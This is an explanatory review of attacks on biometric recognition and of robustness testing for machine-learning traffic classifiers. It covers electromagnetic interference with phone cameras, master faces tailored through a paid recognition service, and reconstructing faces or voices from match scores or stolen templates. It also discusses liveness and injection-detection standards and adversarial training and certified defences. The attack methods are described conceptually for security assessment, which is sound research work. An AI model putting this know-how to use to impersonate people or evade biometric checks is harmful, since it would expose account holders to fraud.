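The morphing detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the attack frames when set to allow 3% false alarms. They were trained on digital morphs, so an optical blend plausibly lacks some of the traces they detect. The attack still failed as a morph, because at most 0.39% of frames matched both people.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka say the attack defeats all three components at once, but they report a separate rate for each. A real attempt would have to pass all three with the same image. If the results were independent, the best matching rate of 9.3% would give an overall success rate of about 1% to 5%, depending on the detectors.

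### Interference with the camera

In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) placed a wire loop around an unmodified phone and generated an electromagnetic field. This interfered with the timing of the camera's image sensor and caused coloured vertical lines in the picture. The phone filmed 50 faces on a laptop screen, with and without interference.

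This mostly makes the recogniser reject the rightful user, which is an attack on availability, but it could also help someone avoid recognition. The next table gives the false non-match rate, the share of genuine comparisons that the software rejected, at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%.

| Recogniser | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
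| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| antelopev2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VeriLook (commercial) | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100.0% |

DINOv3 did worst, but it is a general image model and was not designed for face recognition. VeriLook's result is more worrying because VeriLook is a commercial face recogniser. It failed on every frame for some people and worked normally for the rest, so trying again under the same conditions might not help the people it rejected.

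Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend recognisers trained with ArcFace, a method that pushes different people's vectors further apart, because buffalo_l and antelopev2 both use it and were unaffected. GhostFaceNet also uses ArcFace but did worse, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka attribute to its small size (0.82 million parameters, compared with 25 million and 65 million for the other two). They may be right, but three models are too few to separate the effect of the training method from the effects of size and training data.

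The researchers also compared frames only with other frames from the same video. A real login compares a new image with one from enrolment, probably taken without interference. These images might differ more than two disturbed frames do, so the attack could be more effective than the table suggests. However, the researchers tested one phone model and set the threshold from only 1,225 impostor comparisons. At an FMR of 0.1%, the threshold depends on roughly one pair of faces.

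The paper also reports that VGG-Face accepted disturbed faces as other people 96% of the time at an FMR of 5%. If comparisons were independent, even an undisturbed face would have a 92% chance of matching at least one of the other 49 people at that threshold. Without the same figure for undisturbed faces, it is hard to tell how much the interference raised the rate.

### Master fingerprints and master faces

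An attacker can look for an input that matches as many people as possible instead of imitating one victim. Researchers first did this with fingerprints. Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, explain that these "MasterPrints" exploit small sensors, such as those in phones, that capture only part of a finger. A fragment has fewer distinguishing details than a whole print, so a synthetic fragment can match more people.

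A master face applies the idea to whole faces. The attacker tries to make one synthetic face match the templates of as many people in a data set as possible. Early attacks used an image generator and an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the generator's input and keeps the faces that match the most people. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, suggest that master faces come from dense areas of the embedding space, where a recogniser places many people close together. In their simulated presentation attacks, master faces generally still matched several people.

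Master faces had almost no advantage over an ordinary stranger's face when tested on six newer recognisers. In a 2021 study by Ron Shmelkin and others, a single master face matched between 17% and 22% of people whose images had not been used to create it, at an FMR of 0.1%. But when Terhörst and colleagues tested the original images from this and another study on the newer recognisers at the same FMR, these images matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people. An ordinary stranger's face matches about 0.1% by definition.

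The likely reason is that the original researchers had optimised the faces for particular recognisers, some of them already old. Different recognisers have different dense areas, and newer ones spread people out more evenly. Terhörst and colleagues also calculated that if a recogniser separated everybody perfectly, the best possible master face at one threshold would cover 12.5% of people in a two-dimensional embedding space and 7.5% in three dimensions. They estimate that the share becomes insignificant in the hundreds of dimensions that real systems use.

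### Buying access to the same recogniser

Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, agree that the earlier master faces do no better than random faces on modern systems. They examine whether an attacker could do better by adapting the faces to the target's recogniser. Many organisations use a commercial service, such as Amazon Rekognition, and often disclose which one. Anyone can buy access to the same service and use it to compare their own images. This reveals nothing about the victim, and the target system still allows only a few login attempts and returns only accept or reject for each.

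The service returns a score for each pair of images. With enough scores, the attacker can work out how the embeddings are arranged relative to each other, as you could redraw a map from a table of distances between cities. The map may be rotated, but rotation doesn't change which points are close together. The attacker then looks for a small set of points such that as many people as possible are close enough to match at least one of them, and reconstructs a face for each point.

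Paik and Hwang built this map from photographs of 93,431 people and tested the faces on other data sets. The queries to Amazon's service cost about $100. The table shows the share of people in one test set whom the attacker could impersonate within the permitted number of attempts.

| FMR | Attempts | Random faces | Master faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.493% | 1.365% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 2.920% | 5.218% |
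| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% |

Across all tests on Amazon's service, master faces were between 1.75 and 6.57 times as successful as random ones. The largest improvement on an open-source recogniser was 9.5-fold, but only from 0.008% to 0.076%. The researchers chose the attack settings that gave the best results, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

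An attacker targeting one particular account still has only a 0.143% chance of getting in. The attack is more useful against many accounts. With five attempts on each of 10,000 accounts at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, an attacker would open about 5 accounts with random faces and about 14 with master faces. The attack would also be more useful at an office door that compares each visitor with 1,000 employees. If the matches were independent, the chance that at least one of five faces opened the door would rise from 39% with random faces to 76% with master faces.

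The benefit of paid access to the attacker is less clear. Master faces made with the researchers' own recogniser, without querying Amazon, impersonated 0.039% of people with five attempts at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. This is worse than random faces and much worse than the 0.143% for tailored ones. On the second test set, however, they reached 0.189%, slightly more than the tailored faces' 0.158%. Tailoring had a clearer advantage in most of the other tests.

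All of these results concern digital images. An attacker at a real door would also have to show the faces to a camera, and Paik and Hwang did not test this.

### A face from 100 scores

An attacker who can see the score between a submitted image and the victim's template can use such scores to work out the template. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions and the victim's template was (0.8, 0.6). A face with the embedding (1, 0) would score 0.8, and one with the embedding (0, 1) would score 0.6. These scores are the template's two coordinates. The attacker could then reconstruct a face that produces the same template, without ever having seen the victim.

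Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and Kim and colleagues limited their attacker to 100 queries. The scores therefore reveal only part of the template. The attacker also has to use a surrogate for the target's recogniser, and the surrogate's embeddings are arranged a little differently. The program that turns the estimated template back into a face adds more errors. An earlier attack with 100 queries worked at ordinary thresholds, but when Kim and colleagues repeated it on Amazon Rekognition at a threshold of 99 out of 100, it succeeded for only 0.33% of targets.

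They reduced each source of error in turn. Choosing the 100 query faces to cover the directions in which faces vary most raised the success rate to 46.68%. Correcting for the differences between the surrogate and Amazon's recogniser raised it to 56.10%, and a better reconstruction program raised it to 92.80%. On two other sets of faces, the complete attack succeeded for 95.24% and 96.87% of targets. Against three open-source recognisers at an estimated FMR of one in a million, the success rate ranged from 32.63% to 89.27%.

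Some of the reconstructed faces scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the victim, although they didn't look much like the victim to a person. A strict threshold protects well against strangers who look like the victim, but much less well against an image constructed to have the right embedding.

The attack depends on the surrogate resembling the target. It succeeded for only 0.13% of targets against a recogniser whose embeddings were deliberately arranged differently from those of open-source models. The simulated attacker kept the same surrogate, so this result doesn't show what an attacker who knew about the defence could do.

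Kim and colleagues submitted all the images digitally. They suggest that an attacker could combine the method with an existing way of presenting a fake face, but printing and photographing the face could lower its score, and a liveness check might reject it.

### A voice from 50 scores

*Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to speaker verification. The attacker has no recording of the victim and sees only the scores for submitted audio, but can submit any speech. The more common attack on speech starts with a recording and adds a disturbance too small to notice.

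The main difficulty is turning an estimated speaker embedding back into sound. An embedding describes whose voice it is, but a recording also has words, rhythm and background noise. Hwang and colleagues trained a speech generator so that small changes to its input produce corresponding changes in the speaker embedding. They used 50 scores to estimate the victim's embedding and generated one recording from it.

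In tests on five open-source systems, the attack succeeded for between 62.23% and 91.65% of targets with the threshold at the equal error rate, and for between 17.03% and 59.83% at a stricter threshold. When the same method used an existing speech generator instead, it succeeded for no more than 16% of targets, even at the looser threshold.

A slower version adjusts the speech after each set of scores. It succeeded for all 100 targets tested on each system, with an average of about 300 queries at the looser threshold and 800 at the stricter one. Adjusting the sound wave directly also succeeded every time but needed about 6,300 and 13,600 queries. An attacker with enough queries could therefore already defeat these systems, and the new method mainly lets them do so with far fewer.

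The results were similar for two Chinese-language systems, so the method does not seem to depend on English. With 50 queries, it succeeded for 71.43% and 87.76% of targets at the looser threshold, but for only 4.08% and 16.84% at the stricter one. A stricter threshold therefore protected much better against the 50-query voice attack than against the attack on Amazon's face recogniser.

### Who gets to see the scores?

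Hwang and colleagues argue that an attacker may be able to get the matching score even though an ordinary login screen shows only "accepted" or "rejected", because some online services include the score in the data they send to the user's device. If the comparison runs on a phone that the attacker controls, the attacker may be able to read the score from the phone's memory.

Paik and Hwang are more sceptical that an attacker could get scores against an enrolled person. They treat such access as something an insider might have, such as a developer of the service, and exclude it from their threat model. The studies disagree even though some of the same researchers worked on all three. Both views can be right for different systems, but the 92.8% success rate applies only where scores leak, while the much smaller improvements from master faces apply to a login that gives only a decision.

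Limits on attempts also make these attacks harder. In the attack on Amazon's service, success at the strict threshold was low at first and rose sharply only after about 50 queries. NIST's limit of 50 consecutive failures would therefore stop the attack near the point where it starts to work. A system that allows 100 failures must have a liveness check, which the attacker's images would have to pass. An insider who can query the recogniser directly would face neither the limit nor the liveness check.

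### A face from a stolen template

An attacker who steals a template can reconstruct a face from it without having to estimate the template from scores. *LBFTI* (2026) assumes that the attacker got the template from a leaked database or an intercepted transmission but does not know how the recogniser works internally. The attacker trains a program to turn templates into faces, using face images whose templates are known, and then runs it on the stolen template.

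Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *CLIP-FTI* that earlier reconstructions often had blurred eyes, noses and mouths and did not transfer well to other recognisers. Their method takes extra information about these features from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, combines it with the stolen template and passes the result to an image generator. According to the comparison by Kim and colleagues, it had a success rate of 94.35% at an FMR of 0.1%.

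A reconstruction that works only on the original recogniser stops being useful once the operator replaces the software and enrols everybody again. If it also matches on other recognisers, a leak from one organisation could endanger the same person's accounts elsewhere. *LBFTI* therefore counts a reconstruction as successful only if it exceeds the thresholds of both the system the template came from and a recogniser that the attacker did not use for training.

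## How are biometric systems tested against fakes and injected images?

Laboratories test a biometric system by presenting fakes to it and counting how many it accepts. The best face software now catches nearly all printed photographs and silicone masks. But in an official US test, every algorithm missed at least one kind of fake more than 10% of the time. Tests with injected images, which bypass the camera, are newer and work differently.

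### A second classifier

Presentation attack detection (PAD), or liveness detection, checks whether a face or finger is real, while a separate matcher checks whose it resembles. The system normally lets the user in only if both checks succeed. Passive PAD looks for traces of a fake in an ordinary image, such as the texture of paper or the edge of a phone. Active PAD requires the user to perform an action, such as blinking or turning their head. Some devices add hardware such as a depth sensor or near-infrared light, which provides information that an ordinary photograph does not contain.

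PAD usually produces a score and compares it with a threshold, so it makes two kinds of error, just as a matcher does. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 has a measure for each, and a third for the whole system:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that PAD classifies as real.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that PAD classifies as fake.
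- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostors' fakes that get past both PAD and the matcher. It is the SFAR of a system that includes PAD.

Shadman, Murshed and Hussain (2025), in *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM*, tested a face presentation attack detection (PAD) model on 2,000 real images and 2,000 fakes. It classified 93.33% of them correctly, missing 248 fakes (an APCER of 12.4%) and rejecting 19 real faces (a BPCER of 0.95%). A model with these two error rates swapped would have the same accuracy but be much harder to fool, and it would reject about 13 times as many real users.

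If PAD misses 10% of fakes and the matcher accepts 60% of those, the IAPAR is 6%. The matcher can therefore reject some of the fakes that PAD misses. In the LivDet2025 fingerprint competition, one system's PAD check missed 96.2% of the fakes, but the system as a whole accepted 50.7%.

### The worst fake matters more than the average

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's tests of 82 passive face PAD algorithms from 45 developers. NIST used about 20,000 fake presentations and 21,000 real ones. It did not tell the developers which fakes it would use, although descriptions of all of them were already public. Afterwards it named only the kinds that several developers could detect well.

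The table shows the share of fakes that the algorithms missed when each one rejected 1% of real faces. It covers still images in the impersonation test.

| Kind of fake | Best algorithm | Tenth-best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges usually visible | 0% | 0.8% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 1.2% | 42% |
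| Undisclosed (type 1) | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 13% | 59% |

Different algorithms did best in different rows. One from the company ID R&D missed no photographs with visible edges, but it missed 42% of both type 4 and type 7. Its average miss rate is 16% across the six rows, or about 25% across all images, because type 7 had the most images. Both averages understate the risk from an attacker who has found out that type 7 works, which is 42%. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, APCER is therefore calculated separately for each kind of fake.

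A stricter threshold would catch more fakes, but the same threshold has to work for every type of fake. To miss only 1% of type 4 fakes, ID R&D's algorithm would have to reject 39.5% of real faces. The best algorithm by this measure, from the company Aware, would still reject 20%.

The first two rows differ only in whether the edge of the paper or screen and the hands holding it are in the frame. Some PAD models rely on such clues. Raha and Chae (2025), in *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image*, trained a small model to use the background, because paper or a screen surrounds a fake face. They report an average error of 2.7% on their own recordings, but their test set had only 10 people. An attacker who fills the frame with the photograph removes that clue. Shadman and colleagues found a similar dependence when they mapped which parts of an image influenced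 their model. For one real face, two of the three most important regions were outside the face.

Ngan and colleagues also ran a separate test for detecting people who want to avoid recognition. With both tests set to reject 1% of real faces, an algorithm from the company CyberLink missed 1% of silicone masks in the impersonation test, but its function for detecting evasion missed 60% of the same masks. If that function were allowed to reject 4.1% of real faces, it would miss only 1% of the masks. A small change in threshold can therefore greatly change the share of masks the same software misses.

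Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms and report that the combined score beat the best single algorithm for every kind of impersonation. Some algorithms also did better with video, but this comparison had only 79 impersonation videos.

### What a clean pass proves

Suppose a laboratory presents one kind of fake 150 times and the system accepts none. If the true acceptance rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

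(1 − p)^150

At p = 2% the chance is just under 5%, so the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 2%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. If a system accepted 2% of fakes, an attacker with 50 independent tries would get in about 64% of the time. NIST's limit for systems with PAD is twice that many tries.

Trials are often not independent. If the 150 presentations use the same five masks, the result may be a good measure of how well the system detects those masks but a poor guide to how well it would detect a sixth.

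Ngan and colleagues give the best result for silicone masks as "0 ± 0", but by the formula above, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.4%. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, and because none of the 207 images was missed, no resample could contain a miss.

Companies tend to advertise a passed test as a 0% error rate. Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium* reported that FaceTec had an APCER of 0% in laboratory tests, which included 48 injection attacks. Even if these had been 48 independent trials of a single attack, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 6%. The trials covered several kinds of attack on three platforms, so there is less evidence about each. Testing one kind of fake, however many times, also gives no upper bound for kinds that the laboratory did not try.

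### Fingerprint fakes that PAD had not learned

Orrù and colleagues supplied no training data for LivDet2025, so each team had to choose its own. The test included traditional fakes, made with the help of the finger's owner, and fakes made from prints left on phone screens. The next table shows the APCER for each group, with ranges covering two fingerprint sensors.

| System | Traditional fakes missed | Screen-print fakes missed | Real fingers rejected |
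|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 8.5–14.8% | 14.1–28.2% | 7.5% |
| jiiov | 6.5–7.0% | 46.5–49.3% | 1.3% |
| Derm C, first challenge | 98% | 93–95% | 1.0% |
| Derm C, second challenge | 1.2–3.3% | 40.3–57.5% | 0.9–1.8% |

The first challenge tested PAD together with matching, and the second tested how compactly and quickly a system could describe a fingerprint. Orrù and colleagues do not explain why Derm C did so much worse in the first challenge. A badly placed threshold could be the cause, since the competition fixed it at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Apart from that result, every system missed more of the screen-print fakes, and jiiov missed about seven times as many.

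PAD can also fail on an unfamiliar device. One system, which took fingerprints from photographs instead of a contact sensor, classified at least 95% of images correctly on three phones whose cameras were also represented in its training data. On a fourth phone, it missed only 0.12% of the fakes but rejected 93.5% of the real fingers.

The third challenge added small digital changes to images of fake fingerprints. Orrù and colleagues worked out the changes on a surrogate model, without access to the three systems. The changes raised jiiov's miss rate for four of seven materials, in one case from 30.6% to 78.1%. UNIFESP's miss rate fell for six of the seven. Derm C could not process many of the altered images (up to 88% for one material), so in practice it would reject them. The attack therefore transferred well to only one of the three systems, though Orrù and colleagues describe it as relatively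 naive.

The changes existed only in the image files, so to use them in this form, an attacker would have to bypass the sensor and insert the files directly into the system.

### Images that bypass the camera

An injection attack on a face system replaces the camera's image with a stolen or generated recording. The attacker needs some control over the device, so remote identity checks on a user's own phone or computer are especially exposed.

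Presentation attack detection (PAD) may not help against injected images, because a detector that checks for paper, screens and masks will find none of them in a stolen recording of the real person. It may detect flaws in a generated video, but only if its training covered them. ISO/IEC 30107 covers only what an attacker presents to the sensor, and Ngan and colleagues also excluded injection from their evaluation.

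ISO's working draft standard *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) divides the defences into two groups. The first tries to stop the injection. Software can check for a simulated camera or signs of tampering with the device, and cryptography can protect the images between the camera and the server. The cryptographic protection works only if the system can trust the camera. Manufacturers could build in a cryptographic proof that an image came from a particular camera, but experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* do not expect this to become mandatory soon.

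The second group examines the injected recording. Artefact detection looks for flaws such as unnatural blur around the mouth. A challenge requires the user to do something that a recording made earlier is unlikely to contain. If the user is told to look either left then right or right then left, one prepared video will match half the time. Three movements, each in one of five directions, give 125 possible sequences, so the same video will match less than 1% of the time. The draft recommends that the server choose the sequence, because an attacker who controls the phone could otherwise change it.

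A real-time face generator can follow the instructions. But according to the draft, live fakes usually have more visible flaws than videos prepared in advance, so the two checks complement each other. This advantage will shrink if live generators improve.

### How laboratories test for injection

CEN, a European standards body, published CEN/TS 18099, a specification for testing the detection of injected biometric data, in November 2024. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, it is initially valid for three years, with a review after two on whether to make it a full European standard. The specification covers only attacks that replace a captured sample before feature extraction. It leaves tests with physical fakes to ISO/IEC 30107, so a system that passes can still be vulnerable to a printed photograph. It also does not evaluate cryptographic mechanisms.

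ISO is building on the CEN text. Its 2025 draft has three levels:

| Level | Kinds of injected recording | Ways of injecting them | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None, only a statement of conformity | None | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a test centre |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 days |

In these tests, the evaluator looks for an attack that succeeds once and then tries to reproduce it, rather than estimating an error rate. This makes sense for software because an attacker who can inject one recording can often repeat the process on a large scale. The evaluator also checks that real users can still get in. The draft gives rejecting more than 15% of them as an example of a rate too high for a positive result.

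A successful attack counts against the system only if its difficulty is rated at or below the level being tested. The evaluator rates difficulty by giving points for the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment the attack requires, and for how hard it is to get access to the product and to the victim's biometric data. An attack with 30 to 39 points is "substantial", and one with 40 or more is "high". A system defeated by a 43-point attack that needs an expert can still pass at the substantial level. If new software later lets a beginner carry out the same attack, the attack loses its nine points for expertise and drops to 34, and the unchanged system would then fail at that level.

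A certificate therefore needs a date as well as a level. Laboratories also use different scales. FaceTec's injection test was at "Level 5", while the ISO draft has only three levels. The ISO standard should make results easier to compare, but its publication is planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by a testing company.

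### What the rules require

NIST's current guidelines, SP 800-63-4, apply to people who use US government systems over a network. The volume on authentication sets the limits on false matches and failed attempts. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the 2025 revision also introduced requirements for detecting injection attacks. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, has updated its criteria to match. In Europe, the remote identity standard ETSI 119 461 already requires tests of injection detection and documented evidence of the results.

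The security standard ISO/IEC 19792 (ISO, 2025) sets out general principles for evaluating biometric systems, including their recognition accuracy, presentation attack detection (PAD) and privacy. It excludes requirements on databases and communication channels, so an evaluation that followed only this standard could miss weaknesses that make injection possible.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with adversarial inputs more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and to inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

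The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes remote biometric identification, such as a camera that searches a crowd for people on a watchlist. The list excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The preamble explains that these systems have a smaller effect on fundamental rights than remote identification, which can process the data of many people without their active involvement. A bank's face login is therefore outside the biometric part of the list, even though impostors using fakes are one of the main threats to it.

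Under the 2024 text, the duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

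## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts?

A test of a defence means little unless it uses an adaptive attack, in which the simulated attacker tries to get around the defence. The attacker knows how the defence works and how the operator has configured it, but not the random numbers it will draw. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* notes that many defences fail under adaptive attacks, which suggests that their original tests were too weak.

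Suppose an operator puts a filter in front of a NIDS. The filter computes a suspicion score d and removes every flow that scores above u. An older attack only tries to lower the detector's score f, but an adaptive attacker has to

minimise f(x′) subject to x′ ∈ A(x) and d(x′) ≤ u

The filter may remove every flow that the older attack produces and still let through solutions to this problem, as one of the filters in the NetDiffuser experiment did.

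*RepTC* (2026) proposes traffic classifiers for small internet-connected devices and tests them against a non-adaptive attack that inserts zeros or random bytes into the traffic. The insertions lowered the classifiers' performance, but training on traffic with such insertions made them much more robust. An attacker who chose the bytes to mislead the retrained classifiers might do far more damage than random bytes do.

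### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs. The developer looks for the model parameters θ that

minimise the average, over the training examples, of the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over x′ ∈ A(x)

where y is the correct label and L measures the model's error. PGD usually handles the inner maximum. It moves every feature a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any feature that has gone too far from its original value, and repeats. Ordinary adversarial training then uses the altered example in place of the original.

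Adversarial training is slow because the attacks have to be recomputed as the model changes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* adds that the protection often depends on which attack the developer used in training. In 2020, *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* reported that defences borrowed from image classification did not work against its attack on traffic classifiers because they did not account for the constraints on traffic features.

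PGD changes each feature separately, so it can produce a record in which the shortest gap between packets is longer than the longest gap. A model that trains on such records learns to resist attacks nobody can carry out, and may get worse at classifying real traffic. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) found that ordinary adversarial training made traffic classifiers harder to fool but clearly lowered their accuracy on normal traffic.

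### How PANTS finds valid packets

Jin and Apostolaki's program, PANTS, combines a gradient method with a constraint solver. The gradient method proposes feature values that would fool the classifier, and the solver looks for packets that satisfy a list of equations and inequalities. For models without a gradient, such as random forests, PANTS uses ZOO, which estimates how to change the feature values from the model's outputs.

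The program works through these steps:

1. It computes the original flow's features and finds altered values that fool the classifier.
2. It ranks the features by how much they changed, on a common scale.
3. It takes the top feature and asks the solver for a packet sequence that has the proposed value and obeys the limits on the attacker.
4. If the solver finds one, the program keeps that requirement and adds the next feature. Otherwise, it drops the requirement and moves on.
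5. It computes all the features again from each packet sequence and checks whether the classifier gets the answer wrong.

Suppose a flow has three packets, with sizes of 100, 600 and 200 bytes and gaps of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds before them. The attacker sends the first and third packets and can pad each to 1,500 bytes. The total added delay cannot exceed 20% of the flow's duration, which is 12 milliseconds here. The gradient method proposes a mean size of 400 bytes, a mean gap of 23 milliseconds and a longest gap of 45 milliseconds. The mean size requires 300 bytes of padding and the mean gap requires 9 milliseconds of delay, so both are within the limits. The longest gap requires at least 15 milliseconds of delay, which is over the limit, so PANTS drops that change. The other two changes may still be enough to evade the classifier.

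The last step also takes side effects into account. The program may lack some of the features that the gradient method selected, but it always stays within the limits on the attacker.

Extra packets are hardest for the solver because each possible arrangement is a separate problem. By Jin and Apostolaki's formula, adding up to 20 packets anywhere in a flow of 20 would give about 270 billion arrangements. PANTS instead cuts a long flow into chunks and adds packets only at the end of each chunk. It may miss some attacks this way, but it can generate about 1.7 samples a second.

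### What training with PANTS achieved

Jin and Apostolaki trained a simple neural network, a convolutional network, a Transformer and a random forest for each of three classification tasks, none of which was intrusion detection. The tasks were to recognise VPN traffic, identify which of 18 mobile applications had produced a flow, and estimate the quality of a video call from its packets. An application developer might want to fool such a classifier to get a faster route for the application's traffic.

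They simulated two attackers with full knowledge of the model. The first controlled one end of the connection and could delay the flow by up to 20%, pad up to 20% of the packets and add up to 20 packets. The second controlled a device along the route and could only delay packets.

PANTS found a valid input that fooled the classifier for a median of 35.31% of flows, compared with 19.57% for Amoeba and 10.31% for BAP, the attack from *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*. Success rates varied widely. An attacker at the end of the connection could fool the Transformer for application identification 99.8% of the time. Amoeba did much better in the NetMasquerade experiment, where it could split or pad every packet, but the classifiers there were also different.

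To harden the models, Jin and Apostolaki added flows from PANTS to the original training data, including some that had failed to fool the classifier but were close to its decision boundary. They trained the model further, attacked it again and repeated the process. The next table shows how much this reduced the success of three attacks. Jin and Apostolaki retrained Amoeba's attacking agent against each hardened model so that it could adapt.

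| Source of the added flows | PANTS attack | Amoeba attack | BAP attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANTS | 57.65% | 49.98% | 50.52% | 52.72% |
| Amoeba | 20.89% | 36.89% | 7.50% | 21.76% |

These must be relative reductions, since BAP's median success rate was only about 10% to begin with. On average, an attack that had worked on 40% of flows would still work on about 19%. This is an improvement, but it would barely hinder an attacker who can try several flows.

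Jin and Apostolaki report no loss of accuracy, which is nearly right. Among the VPN classifiers, the highest accuracy went from 94.0% to 93.8% and the lowest from 89.0% to 86.0%. The changes on the other two tasks were similar or smaller. The same training process with PGD's records instead of PANTS's did not make the models more robust, so it seems to matter that the packets are valid.

The hardened models also resisted stronger attackers than those in their training. One attacker had limits twice as high on delays, padding and extra packets, and could also split packets. The simple network for application identification was 72% more robust against this attacker than before hardening. This is good evidence that the training did more than block attacks within one set of limits. But PANTS can only report the attacks it finds, and it does not claim to protect against every possible attack.

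### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that does not depend on finding the best attack. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise in each feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. If a share p of all possible noisy copies get the same answer, and p is above one half, the smoothed answer stays the same for every change of length at most

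R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the classifier's boundary is a straight line at right angles to the attacker's path. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the original point is 0.32 from the line. An attacker who moves the point by 0.32 reaches the line, where the votes split evenly. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other boundary with the same p lets the attacker succeed with a smaller move.

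Knowing all this does not help an adaptive attacker whose change stays within the radius. In practice, the system has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If 200 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.966 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the guaranteed radius can then be at most about 0.46, however stable the classifier is.

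### One inserted packet

The usefulness of a radius of 0.32 depends on what it measures. In the earlier flow, with packets of 100, 200, 100 and 600 bytes, adding one 1,500-byte packet raises the maximum packet size from 0.4 to 1, on a scale where 1,500 bytes is 1. That change of 0.6 is almost twice the radius, so the guarantee does not cover the new flow. The packet count, total size and mean size change as well.

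*BARS* (2023) adapted smoothing to traffic classifiers, including an intrusion detector that learns only from normal traffic. It still defines the permitted change in terms of features, and Jin and Apostolaki point out that one dummy packet can easily exceed that limit. *Robustness Certification for DNN-Based Network Traffic Classifiers via MARS* (2024) gives each feature its own radius, which suits traffic better because features have different units and ranges. But the radius for maximum packet size would still have to reach 0.6 to cover the packet in the example.

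Jin and Apostolaki consider the results of adversarial training a better indication of real risk, because certified robustness is always lower than robustness in attack experiments. But a failed attack only shows that one attacker did not succeed, while a certificate guarantees a minimum level of robustness under its assumptions. A stronger objection is that the certificate does not cover packet insertion, which is an ordinary attack.

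Randomly deleting packets is one way to defend against an attacker who inserts them. Suppose the system makes each copy of a flow by deleting every packet with a probability of 70%, and 90% of the copies are classified as hostile. If the attacker adds one packet, it is deleted from 70% of the copies, and those look exactly like copies of the original flow. At least 0.7 × 90% = 63% of all copies will therefore still be classified as hostile. With two added packets, the minimum falls to 44%, so a hostile majority is no longer guaranteed. The drawback is that the classifier has to work on flows with most of their packets missing.

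An attacker can add a packet and also pad the others. If one insertion has already reduced p from 0.9 to 0.63, the radius left for other changes falls from 0.32 to 0.08 when σ is 0.25. Certifying each kind of change separately therefore doesn't guarantee robustness against an attacker who uses both limits in full. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out the joint worst case for inputs that mix continuous and discrete data, though not specifically for traffic.

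### CertTA

*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses smoothing that accounts for padding, delays and inserted packets together, and its guarantee covers traffic attacks that mix them. Its limits are expressed as changes an attacker makes to packets, so they are much easier to compare with a threat model than a distance between lists of statistics.

Yan and colleagues tested CertTA on six classifiers, which used flow statistics, raw bytes or packet sequences, against the Amoeba, Blanket and Prism attacks. They report that CertTA gave much stronger guarantees than BARS and two other methods, with very little loss of performance on unaltered traffic. An attacker can still exceed the certified limits, for instance by adding too many packets.

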